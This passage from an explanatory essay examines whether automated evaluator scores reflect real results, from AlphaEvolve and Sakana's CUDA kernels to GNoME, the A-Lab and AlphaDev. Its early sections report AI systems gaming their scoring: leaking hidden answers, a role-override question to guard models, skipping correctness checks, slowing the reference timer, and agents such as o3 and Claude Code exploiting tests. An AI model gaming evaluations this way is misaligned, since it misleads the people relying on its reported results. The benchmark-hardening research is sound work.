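Using cheap language models inside the evaluator also led to exploits. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by sending simple questions to a language model that had been given the function. The search began to favour programs whose questions got the model to reveal it. The researchers then restricted the model to answering yes or no. This stopped the leak, but the model often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

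In another experiment, the programs had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning guards, some of whom lie, about which door hides a $110 prize. The evaluator used cheap language models as the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a correct strategy that should have guaranteed the prize, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve eventually earned the full $110 with an exploit, a question that told the models to abandon their roles and tell the truth.

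### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the programs that run on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. The company claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (Hackster, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

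Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm these gains. The web page *AI CUDA Engineer* quotes a statement in which the company credited a reader, @main_horse, whose tests had shown that the system was cheating. A memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company said the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. It apologised, strengthened the evaluation code and promised a revised paper.

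Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark where a kernel must match the output of some PyTorch code and run faster. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that exploited flaws had passed with apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A single false speed-up of 100 times adds about 0.5 to an ordinary average over 200 tasks.

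The researchers also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on a range of inputs and starting values and measures its running time in several ways. On this benchmark, the system's kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### What KernelBench let through

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes several kinds of exploit. Some submissions called existing library functions instead of doing the work in a new kernel. Some calculated nothing, and the evaluator read the correct answer that the reference program had left in memory. Others did their work where the timer didn't measure it.

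Some of the tasks were themselves faulty. One type of task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then took the average. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the answer is always 0.001, so a kernel can return that value without reading its input. Such a kernel is correct, but its speed doesn't measure skill at writing kernels. The evaluation organisation METR removed 43 tasks for this and other flaws, such as outputs so close to zero that they were within the margin of error.

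Even a sound task can have weak tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that KernelBench's random inputs didn't cover different sizes, memory layouts or hardware. KernelBench also passed a kernel whose parallel threads read one another's results without waiting for them to be ready. Such a kernel can pass a test and still fail later, because the outcome depends on which thread finishes first.

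The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. The ordinary method needs about 137 billion operations to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format used, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. A faster time suggests that something is wrong, unless the kernel uses a method like Strassen's that needs fewer operations. This check catches only impossible times, so if a genuine kernel takes 1 millisecond, a fake one timed at 0.5 milliseconds would still pass.

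### How often do coding agents exploit their scoring?

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works at the command line. They told three leading models to pass each task's tests without solving the task, and did not show them the test code. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

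This figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often agents cheat without being asked to. It may also be too low, since stronger models or more attempts could find further exploits. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement in which OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. That figure counts runs rather than tasks, so the two aren't comparable.

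Some agents also exploit tests without being told to. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) reports clear cases in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Using agents to repair evaluators

Zhong and colleagues also used language models to find and repair faults, in a loop with three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass the tests without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the evaluator to reject the exploit.
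3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver still passes.

Letting the hacker read the evaluator's code helped it find exploits that it would otherwise have missed. For example, a speed-up is the reference program's time divided by the kernel's time, so a hacker can raise the score by slowing the reference program instead of speeding up the kernel. On one task, hackers who could read the code did this twice, and one of these attempts reached a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no hacker tried it.

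The loop ran on a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then attacked the repaired evaluators with stronger models, which could not see the code. They described a known exploit to the models in some attacks and gave no hints in others. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Attacking model | Hints | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
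| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 39% | 17% |

The repairs probably worked better on KernelBench than on Terminal Bench because KernelBench tasks share one evaluator, so a repair for one task protects the others. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests. The KernelBench results come from attacks on a single task, although the other tasks at that level use the same evaluator.

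Repairs can also block valid solutions. To save money on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and the mistake went undetected because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

### What each repair can miss

Fresh random inputs prevent a program from memorising the expected answers, but they can easily miss rare errors. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests. KernelBench's developers now offer inputs from several distributions, including some with more extreme values. However, Gabor and Lynch found that extra hidden tests barely improved the detection of exploits.

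Isolation means running the scoring code where the candidate program can't reach it, for example by keeping the timer in a separate process. This stops the program from altering the clock or copying the reference answer. It doesn't help when the tests accept a program they should reject, as with the softmax task.

An equivalence proof shows that a program gives the same output as a reference program for every allowed input. It covers the rare cases that random tests miss, but it can be too strict for fast numerical code. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. A kernel that adds numbers in a different order from the reference may be acceptable without being exactly equivalent.

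It is easier to prove that a kernel is safe, meaning that it uses only the memory it should and its threads don't interfere with one another, though a safe kernel can still calculate the wrong answer. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a system that attempted such proofs for 1,370 kernels. Some attempts were inconclusive. On KernelBench, three quarters of the inconclusive attempts involved matrix multiplication or related operations, partly because the system couldn't fully model the library functions those kernels call. Many of the successful proofs depend on stated assumptions about the kernel or the library.

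People can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, as @main_horse did. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends that someone inspect every high-scoring result, because "even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge". But people can't read everything a large search produces, so researchers often use language models to choose which results to inspect. Gabor and Lynch found that a language model was very good at recognising clear-cut exploits.

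Subtle errors are harder to spot. Lange and colleagues tuned language models to predict whether a kernel would compile, use memory correctly and give accurate results. The models were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, respectively, on sets of only 30 kernels each. They are useful for choosing which kernels to test first, which is how the researchers used them, but much too unreliable for a final check.

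### Searching with one score and accepting with another

Exact checks can be too slow to run on every candidate. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues had to choose between a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals and let some errors through, and a slower one that used exact fractions. A two-stage design avoids this choice. The search uses a fast, approximate score, and a result is accepted only if a separate exact verifier confirms it.

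Zadeh used this design in October 2026 to lower the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent. The quality of his construction depends on the smallest of three quantities at each of several stages. During the search, he scored the average of the three instead, with a penalty for differences between them. An average can make a candidate look better than it is. For example, the average of 7, 9 and 11 is 9, but only the 7 counts. He therefore chose the final candidate by the true minimum and drew no conclusion about the exponent from the approximate score.

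He then converted the candidate's parameters to exact fractions and passed them to a program that uses none of the optimiser's code. This program rebuilds the construction and recalculates the bound. The formula contains logarithms, which usually can't be written as fractions, so the program uses interval arithmetic, which keeps each value between two known limits. For example, log₂ 3 is between 1.58 and 1.59, so 5 log₂ 3 is between 7.90 and 7.95, which proves that it is greater than 7.8.

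The proof of the new bound required one final quantity to be positive, and the verifier showed that it is at least 8.5 × 10⁻⁹. The optimiser's estimate of the bound agreed with the verifier's to 13 decimal places, so rounding had not caused a problem, but only the verifier's calculation counts as proof. The proof also relies on a published theorem that turns such constructions into algorithms, which Zadeh did not formalise in a proof assistant. The verifier could contain a mistake, although it has few dependencies and anyone can read and run it.

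AlphaEvolve's evaluator for matrix multiplication schemes includes the exact step in every evaluation by rounding entries to whole numbers or halves. This works only when a correct scheme with such entries exists, and a correct scheme that needed thirds would fail the test. Zadeh had more freedom because he was proving an inequality that held with a little room to spare, so he could use any fractions close enough to the optimiser's numbers.

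Rounding is less useful for kissing numbers, where the best positions for the spheres may not have simple coordinates. Georgiev and colleagues instead had AlphaEvolve reduce the total overlap between spheres to less than about 10⁻²⁰. They could then prove that the approximate arrangement can be turned into an exact one with no overlap.

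## Does a computed stability score predict a useful material?

Zadeh could confirm his promising matrix multiplication construction with exact arithmetic, but researchers looking for new materials have no such check. They usually start by calculating whether a crystal is stable, meaning that it has no tendency to break down into other compounds. This score is a proxy for whether someone can make and use the material. A good score makes it more likely that the compound can exist, but it is very weak evidence that the compound would be useful. When two well-known projects made predicted compounds in the laboratory, other chemists concluded that the products were already known.

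Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard way to calculate a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. An exact calculation would track how the position of each electron depends on all the others, which is feasible only for very small systems. DFT instead uses the electron density, the concentration of electrons at each point in space. In principle, the density determines the lowest energy exactly, but nobody knows the full formula, so researchers use approximate formulas called functionals. A program moves the atoms until the energy stops falling and returns the final value. It normally treats the crystal as a small block of atoms that repeats perfectly in every direction, at absolute zero.

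### Energy above hull

A compound with a low energy can still be unstable, because the same atoms might have an even lower energy as a mixture of other substances. Suppose elements A and B each have an energy of 0, and the compound AB has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A new compound, A₃B, could separate into pure A and AB. Two of its four atoms would end up in pure A, at 0, and two in AB, at −0.50, for an average of −0.25 eV per atom.

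If you plot energy against composition, the energies of the lowest-energy mixtures form a line called the convex hull. A compound's energy above hull is its height above that line. Suppose the hull is at −0.25 eV per atom for the composition A₃B. A candidate at −0.20 is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, so it could lower its energy by separating into the mixture on the hull. A candidate at −0.30 is below the hull, so the hull is redrawn to pass through it and its energy above hull is zero.

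The new point can make other compounds unstable. A compound A₂B at −0.35 is stable when compared only with A and AB, because a mixture of those two has an energy of −0.333. Once A₃B joins the hull at −0.30, a mixture of A₃B and AB reaches −0.367, which puts A₂B 0.017 above the hull. The score therefore depends on which competing compounds researchers have found so far.

### Errors, heat and disorder

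DFT's errors can be larger than these margins. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, give the example of LaMnO₃, an oxide of lanthanum and manganese. DFT places it 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, although chemists have often made it. The same error made a related compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, appear stable, but every attempt to make that compound produced LaMnO₃ instead. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would be above the hull.

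A compound above the hull can still be useful. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at normal pressure, but it doesn't turn into graphite at any noticeable rate.

The score also ignores heat. Chemists make most of these compounds at hundreds of degrees, where entropy favours disorder. Take Mg₃NiO₄, which has three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the predicted crystal, each metal has its own fixed positions, but in a furnace the two metals may scatter at random over all of them. Complete randomness lowers the free energy, which determines stability at a given temperature, by

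*kT* (¾ ln(4/3) + ¼ ln 4)

per metal atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.062 eV per metal atom, or 0.031 eV per atom overall, because half the atoms are oxygen. An ordered crystal could therefore have the lower energy at absolute zero by 0.02 eV per atom and still lose to the random version in the furnace.

### How GNoME found 381,000 stable crystals

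Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for finding crystals on or below the known hull. DFT is too slow to run on every candidate, so they trained neural networks to predict its results. The main search works as follows:

1. GNoME replaces elements in known crystals with similar ones. It can also replace only some of an element's atoms, which gives more varied structures. This step produced more than a billion candidates over the whole search.
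2. Ten neural networks predict each candidate's energy. GNoME keeps the candidates that look stable or nearly so, allowing a margin of 0.05 eV per atom.
3. DFT calculates the energy of the most promising structure for each chemical composition.
4. The networks train on the new results, and the stable crystals become starting points for further replacements.

A second search starts from a chemical formula alone. If the networks consider the formula promising, GNoME tries 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

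The researchers repeated the cycle six times. In the main search, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. The networks' average error fell to 0.011 eV per atom, but this is measured against DFT, so it doesn't include DFT's own errors.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many of them competed with one another, as A₂B and A₃B do in the example, leaving 381,000 new crystals on the updated hull. These also displaced at least 5,000 compounds that earlier databases had listed as stable.

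Merchant and colleagues then recalculated some of the energies with a more accurate functional. About 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable, as did 87% of those tested with four, so roughly one in seven of these predictions failed even before any laboratory test. In the Materials Project, a widely used public database, 90% remained stable.

The best evidence that the score picks out real compounds is that other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals. That is about 0.2% of the 381,000, but nobody has tried to make most of the others, so the figure doesn't show how often attempts would succeed or fail.

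### Are they new, and are they materials?

DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described the roughly 380,000 stable crystals as materials "that could power future technologies". Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, objected that a compound becomes a material only when it shows some useful function, and that nobody had demonstrated one for these crystals. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful.

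Their objections to the list of 384,870 structures include the following:

- **Radioactive elements:** 18,138 entries contain elements such as promethium, actinium and protactinium, which are available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these are about 11% of the list. DFT treats a radioactive atom like any other, so the score doesn't penalize them.
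- **Strange chemistry:** TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than the usual rules of valence allow, and its predicted structure contains many separate fluorine molecules.
- **Unlikely order:** TbSmSeO₂ gives terbium and samarium separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. In practice they would almost certainly mix at random, which would make the crystal a close relative of the known compound La₂SeO₂.

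Unlikely ordering also affects the statistics for the whole list, because giving similar atoms separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical. Many crystals look the same if you reflect every atom through a central point. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list lack this symmetry, and they account for about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in a standard database of known crystals, only one lacks it, and that type covers 1% of structures.

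Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for each structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the entries had such a counterpart, this result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Merchant and colleagues, however, had used software to count more than 45,500 new structure types. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since an ordered version of a known disordered crystal can count as a new type.

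The critics found the overall compositions credible, thought the list must contain some novel compounds, and recommended improving the method by building in more knowledge of chemistry. For example, a filter could account for the very similar behaviour of the rare-earth elements.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media, for its article *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all the paper's claims. It pointed to the hundreds of crystals that others had made, and said that many predictions deliberately used known structures with different elements. The last point reasonably answers the complaint about familiar structures, since chemists often find new compounds by substituting elements, but it doesn't explain why similar atoms should occupy separate positions.

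### The A-Lab

Szymanski and colleagues built the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to make predicted compounds with little human help. Robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. One model chooses ingredients by comparing the target with compounds in published recipes, and another chooses the temperature. If none of the models' recipes gives a product that is more than half target material, an algorithm uses the results to suggest new recipes.

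The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

This count relied on an automated evaluator. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software simulated the pattern of each target from its predicted structure. A neural network then compared the measured pattern with those of the target and known compounds. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and took the most common answer. Finally, a program used Rietveld refinement to adjust details such as the spacing between atoms until the calculated pattern fit the measured one as closely as possible.

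A good fit means that the target could have produced the pattern, but a known compound might fit equally well, so an evaluator has to test known compounds too.

### Why Leeman and colleagues found nothing new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray patterns of 43 compounds, the original 41 and two more that the team had made with human help. They concluded that none was new. Of the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems:

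| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The team identified the compound correctly, but it was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ has two of these problems. The predicted ordered crystal would produce a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggests a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, in which the size changes roughly in proportion to the amount of nickel. The unit measures 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. That is about a quarter of the way from magnesium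 oxide to nickel oxide, which matches the recipe's one part nickel to three parts magnesium. Chemists have studied these mixtures for many years.

X-rays can't always distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. Tin and antimony atoms, for example, have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. One of the A-Lab's targets was an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony, and its predicted X-ray pattern is nearly identical to that of a disordered version reported in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that the A-Lab made the known, disordered version.

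### The authors' answer and correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In January 2026, Nature published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The correction also changes "novel" to "inorganic" in the paper's title, which was originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes, judged four inconclusive, and removed one compound they had included in the training data by mistake. The success rate is now 36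 of 57, or 63%.

The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. By that standard, the A-Lab can succeed by making a known compound. Making dozens of intended compositions in 17 days is still an achievement for a robotic laboratory, but it doesn't show that the stability score led to new compounds.

The corrected results also give a limited test of the stability score. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a target's computed stability and whether they could make it. However, 50 of the 57 targets were computed to be stable, and the other seven were within 0.01 eV per atom of the hull. Without any clearly unstable targets, the experiment couldn't show how much stability affects whether a material can be made.

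The choice of recipe mattered a great deal, as only 30% of the recipes produced their targets. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 had reactions that were too slow under the conditions it used. The researchers later made two of these by regrinding the products and heating them to a higher temperature. Errors in DFT had probably made three other targets, including La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable when they were not.

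### MatterGen's one compound

GNoME alters known crystals and filters the results. MatterGen, a model from Microsoft, generates crystal structures directly and can target a chosen property. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025) describes a test based on bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression from all sides. Steel's is roughly 160 gigapascals (GPa).

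The researchers generated 32,768 candidates, 8,192 for each of four targets from 50 to 200 GPa. Filtering for novelty, stability and other properties left 75. Experts chose four to make, and one synthesis succeeded, producing a disordered version of the predicted compound, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The target for this compound was 200 GPa, DFT predicted 222 GPa, and the measured value was within 20% of the target.

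Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that TaCr₂O₆, a compound MatterGen predicted, was already in the model's training data. The database entry describes a disordered crystal, and the novelty filter did not match the ordered version to it. In Juelsholt's supporting information, the best fit to the X-ray pattern is a mixture of chromium oxide and a main compound with about 1.3 chromium atoms per tantalum atom, rather than the two that TaCr₂O₆ would need.

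A stiffness measurement close to the target doesn't confirm the predicted structure, because DFT predicts almost the same value, 219 GPa, for two other ordered arrangements of the same atoms. The measurement does suggest that MatterGen can propose a compound with roughly the right stiffness, although one success is very little evidence.

### Testing the models that predict stability

A neural network can be accurate on average and still be a poor filter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are 0.02 eV per atom below the known hull and the other 900 are 0.01 eV per atom above it. Suppose also that the network's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 0.011 eV per atom, the same as GNoME's. If you kept every candidate predicted to be below the hull, you would keep about 93 of the stable ones and about 210 of the unstable ones, so only about 30% of those you kept would be stable.

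Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, designed the Matbench Discovery benchmark to expose this problem. It tests how well a model selects stable crystals before they are checked with DFT, instead of only measuring the model's average error. In early results, the best models had F1 scores of about 0.6. F1 combines the share of accepted crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals that the model accepts, and a perfect score is 1. Among their 10,000 most confident predictions, the best models found stable crystals up to five times as often as random selection would.

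The benchmark uses DFT results as the correct answers, so a model with a perfect score would still reproduce DFT's errors. Researchers have also trained models to predict directly whether chemists can make a compound. These models are harder to test, because a failed synthesis doesn't prove that another recipe wouldn't work. Existing models tend to overestimate the chance that a compound can be made, so chemists would probably fail to make many of the compounds these models accept.

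### From a stable crystal to a useful one

The stability score doesn't measure how well a material would do a particular job. Merchant and colleagues therefore applied further filters and found 528 promising lithium conductors, which could replace the liquid in a battery. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that the examples in the paper contain elements such as tellurium and iodine. These elements let lithium move easily, but their compounds usually break down too readily at a battery's voltages. Compounds of oxygen or fluorine resist this breakdown but hold lithium more tightly. A search that scored only conductivity would therefore favour materials likely to fail in a battery.

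Predicting a property for a new class of materials can also be difficult. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* (2026) used MatterGen to look for materials that produce an electric current in light, and screened 12,800 candidates. Generation became unreliable for crystals with more than 20 atoms in the repeating unit. In earlier work, similar models did much worse on carbides and compounds rich in rare-earth elements, which are scarce in the training data.

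Some searches have led to new compounds in the laboratory, but far fewer than the databases might suggest. Helix (2026) reports that a team led by Nanyang Technological University used machine learning to search oxides containing two other elements and obtained two new crystals. None of the papers on GNoME, the A-Lab or MatterGen reports a product that uses one of their compounds.

Other autonomous laboratories measure how well a material performs instead of predicting its stability. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (2026) describes SPINBOT, a robotic system that makes solar cells from perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light well. It varied ten settings in the manufacturing process and produced cells that converted more than 23% of the light's energy into electricity. This score is measured on a working device, so it is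 much closer to the goal than energy above hull. But a quick efficiency test doesn't measure whether a cell is cheap to make or will last for many years outdoors, as a commercial cell must.

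## Does use in production show that a discovered algorithm works?

Over months of production use, engineers learn things that an evaluator can't test, such as whether an algorithm gives correct results under load, whether it saves more than it costs to install, and whether they can maintain it. But a company usually runs only one algorithm for a given job. If its costs fall by 5% after a switch and nothing else has changed, the new algorithm is better than the old one. A third algorithm might have saved 10%, and a company with different machines might save nothing.

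### Google's data-centre scheduler

Borg, Google's scheduler, assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, and a machine with no free memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call such idle capacity stranded. Assigning the jobs is a version of the bin packing problem from FunSearch's experiments, except that every item has two sizes.

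AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and evolved a function that scores each machine for a given job. Let *c* be the processor capacity the job needs divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. Novikov and colleagues give the winning formula:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when *c* equals *m* and to more than 2 otherwise, so they favour machines where the job would take equal shares of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

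| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 5 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 20 | 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B scores worst because the job would leave it with 18 free processors but only 1 GB of free memory. Machine C scores best. Best fit, the standard rule that FunSearch started from, would rank A above C because A would have less space left over.

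Borg first works out which machines are available and able to run the job, and the formula only ranks those. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity, but it couldn't assign a job to a machine that can't run it.

The researchers scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. After Google introduced the formula in all its data centres, measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's total computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

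This is good evidence that the simulator was accurate and that the new rule beats the old one. Novikov and colleagues preferred the formula to a deep reinforcement learning approach because the formula performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. They don't report a comparison with other companies' schedulers, a margin of error for the 0.7%, or how they allowed for changes in workload after the switch.

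The gain may not carry over to other companies' data centres, because the formula is tailored to Google's workloads and machines. If a company's jobs used processors and memory in the same proportions as its machines provide them, it would have little stranded capacity to recover.

### Kernels and circuits

To multiply large matrices, a chip cuts them into tiles small enough for its fast memory. The best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing tile sizes in a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The researchers collected matrix shapes from users of the kernel. The evaluator timed each rule on real TPUs using half of these shapes, and the researchers kept the other half to test the resulting rule.

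The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The reduction in training time is much smaller because training involves a lot of other work. If the kernel now does 1.23 times as much work per second, it must have taken about 5% of the training time before. Anyone estimating the savings needs the 1% figure, which a test of the kernel alone can't provide.

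AlphaEvolve also edited code that a compiler had generated for attention, the central calculation in transformer models. The edits made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Unlike a new tile size, an edit to this code could change the answer, so the evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The speed-ups are for one model configuration on GPUs, and Novikov and colleagues don't report what the edits saved in production.

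AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips by removing unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. However, the software that later turns the circuit description into a detailed design independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway. AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, list more efficient TPU circuits among AlphaEvolve's proven results without mentioning the overlap.

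Google has since used AlphaEvolve on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a key operation now takes 4 milliseconds instead of 10. The largest speedup came from removing a conversion to 8-bit whole numbers, which was unnecessary because the inputs run from 0 to 255 and the chip's usual 16-bit format already represents all of those values exactly.

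Their evaluator encrypts random inputs, runs the new code and checks the decrypted results. A programmer still reviews the best program before merging it, because proving automatically that it is equivalent to the original is an unsolved research problem. The researchers also warn that a faster kernel often doesn't speed up the whole task, because moving data between chips takes time. Where they could, they therefore scored programs on the time taken by a complete operation.

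### AlphaDev's code in the C++ library

Anyone can read how LLVM adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines, whereas outsiders can't inspect Google's scheduler or its training runs. Marco Gelmi of DeepMind submitted the routines in January 2022, more than a year before the AlphaDev paper appeared. The discussion under Gelmi's *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022) lasted ten weeks, and the reviewers asked about several things that AlphaDev's reward had not covered.

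One question was which types of data the routines should handle. The routines' speed depends on conditional moves, which the compiler doesn't produce for every type. When Gelmi tried the routines on numbers that may be missing, lists of four and five items took about 14% longer to sort on an ARM processor. LLVM therefore uses them only for plain numbers.

The sort's speed also depends on how the user wants the items compared. A program can supply its own comparison function, for example to sort customer numbers by each customer's spending. AlphaDev's routines make more comparisons on average than the old ones, which slows the sort down if each comparison takes a lot of work. After a reviewer raised this, Gelmi restricted the routines to simple comparisons such as "less than".

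The review also improved the library's tests. One reviewer noticed that the new code made unnecessary copies of the comparison function, and that an existing test should have caught this but hadn't. The sorting tests had also checked only that the output was in order, so a function that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 would have passed. Gelmi added a check that the output contains the same items as the input.

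The reviewer who approved the change said the improvement came basically from conditional moves, which is further evidence that AlphaDev's removal of an instruction made little difference.

LLVM merged the routines on 8 April 2022. *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) tidied and renamed the surrounding code but kept the routines, which were still in LLVM's source code in May 2026. Four years in a widely used library is strong evidence that the routines are correct and that other engineers can maintain them.

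Wide use can also reveal problems outside the new code. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), an account of a larger change to the same sorting function, describes bugs that can appear when a library switches algorithms. For example, a program may rely on the order in which the old function left equal items. AlphaDev's routines are less likely to cause this problem because they sort only plain numbers, and equal whole numbers are interchangeable.

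Adoption doesn't show that the routines are the fastest available, because the reviewers' job was to decide whether the new code was better than the old code, which it was. Ashouri's *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`* (March 2024) proposed a version that would have made the compiled three-number routine one instruction shorter on common desktop processors. Klauser closed the proposal that September, and the library still has the earlier form. Neri's routine for three numbers had also beaten AlphaDev's in his own tests.

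### The AlphaChip dispute

Google makes a much stronger claim for AlphaChip, an AI system that lays out chips. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory, and a huge number of much smaller components called standard cells. AlphaChip places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a conventional method then positions clusters of standard cells around them. AlphaChip's reward is the negative of a proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, component crowding and wiring congestion.

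Engineers ultimately care about the finished chip's speed, power use and area, which they can calculate accurately only after working out all the wiring. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a layout's quality also depends on factors such as power delivery.

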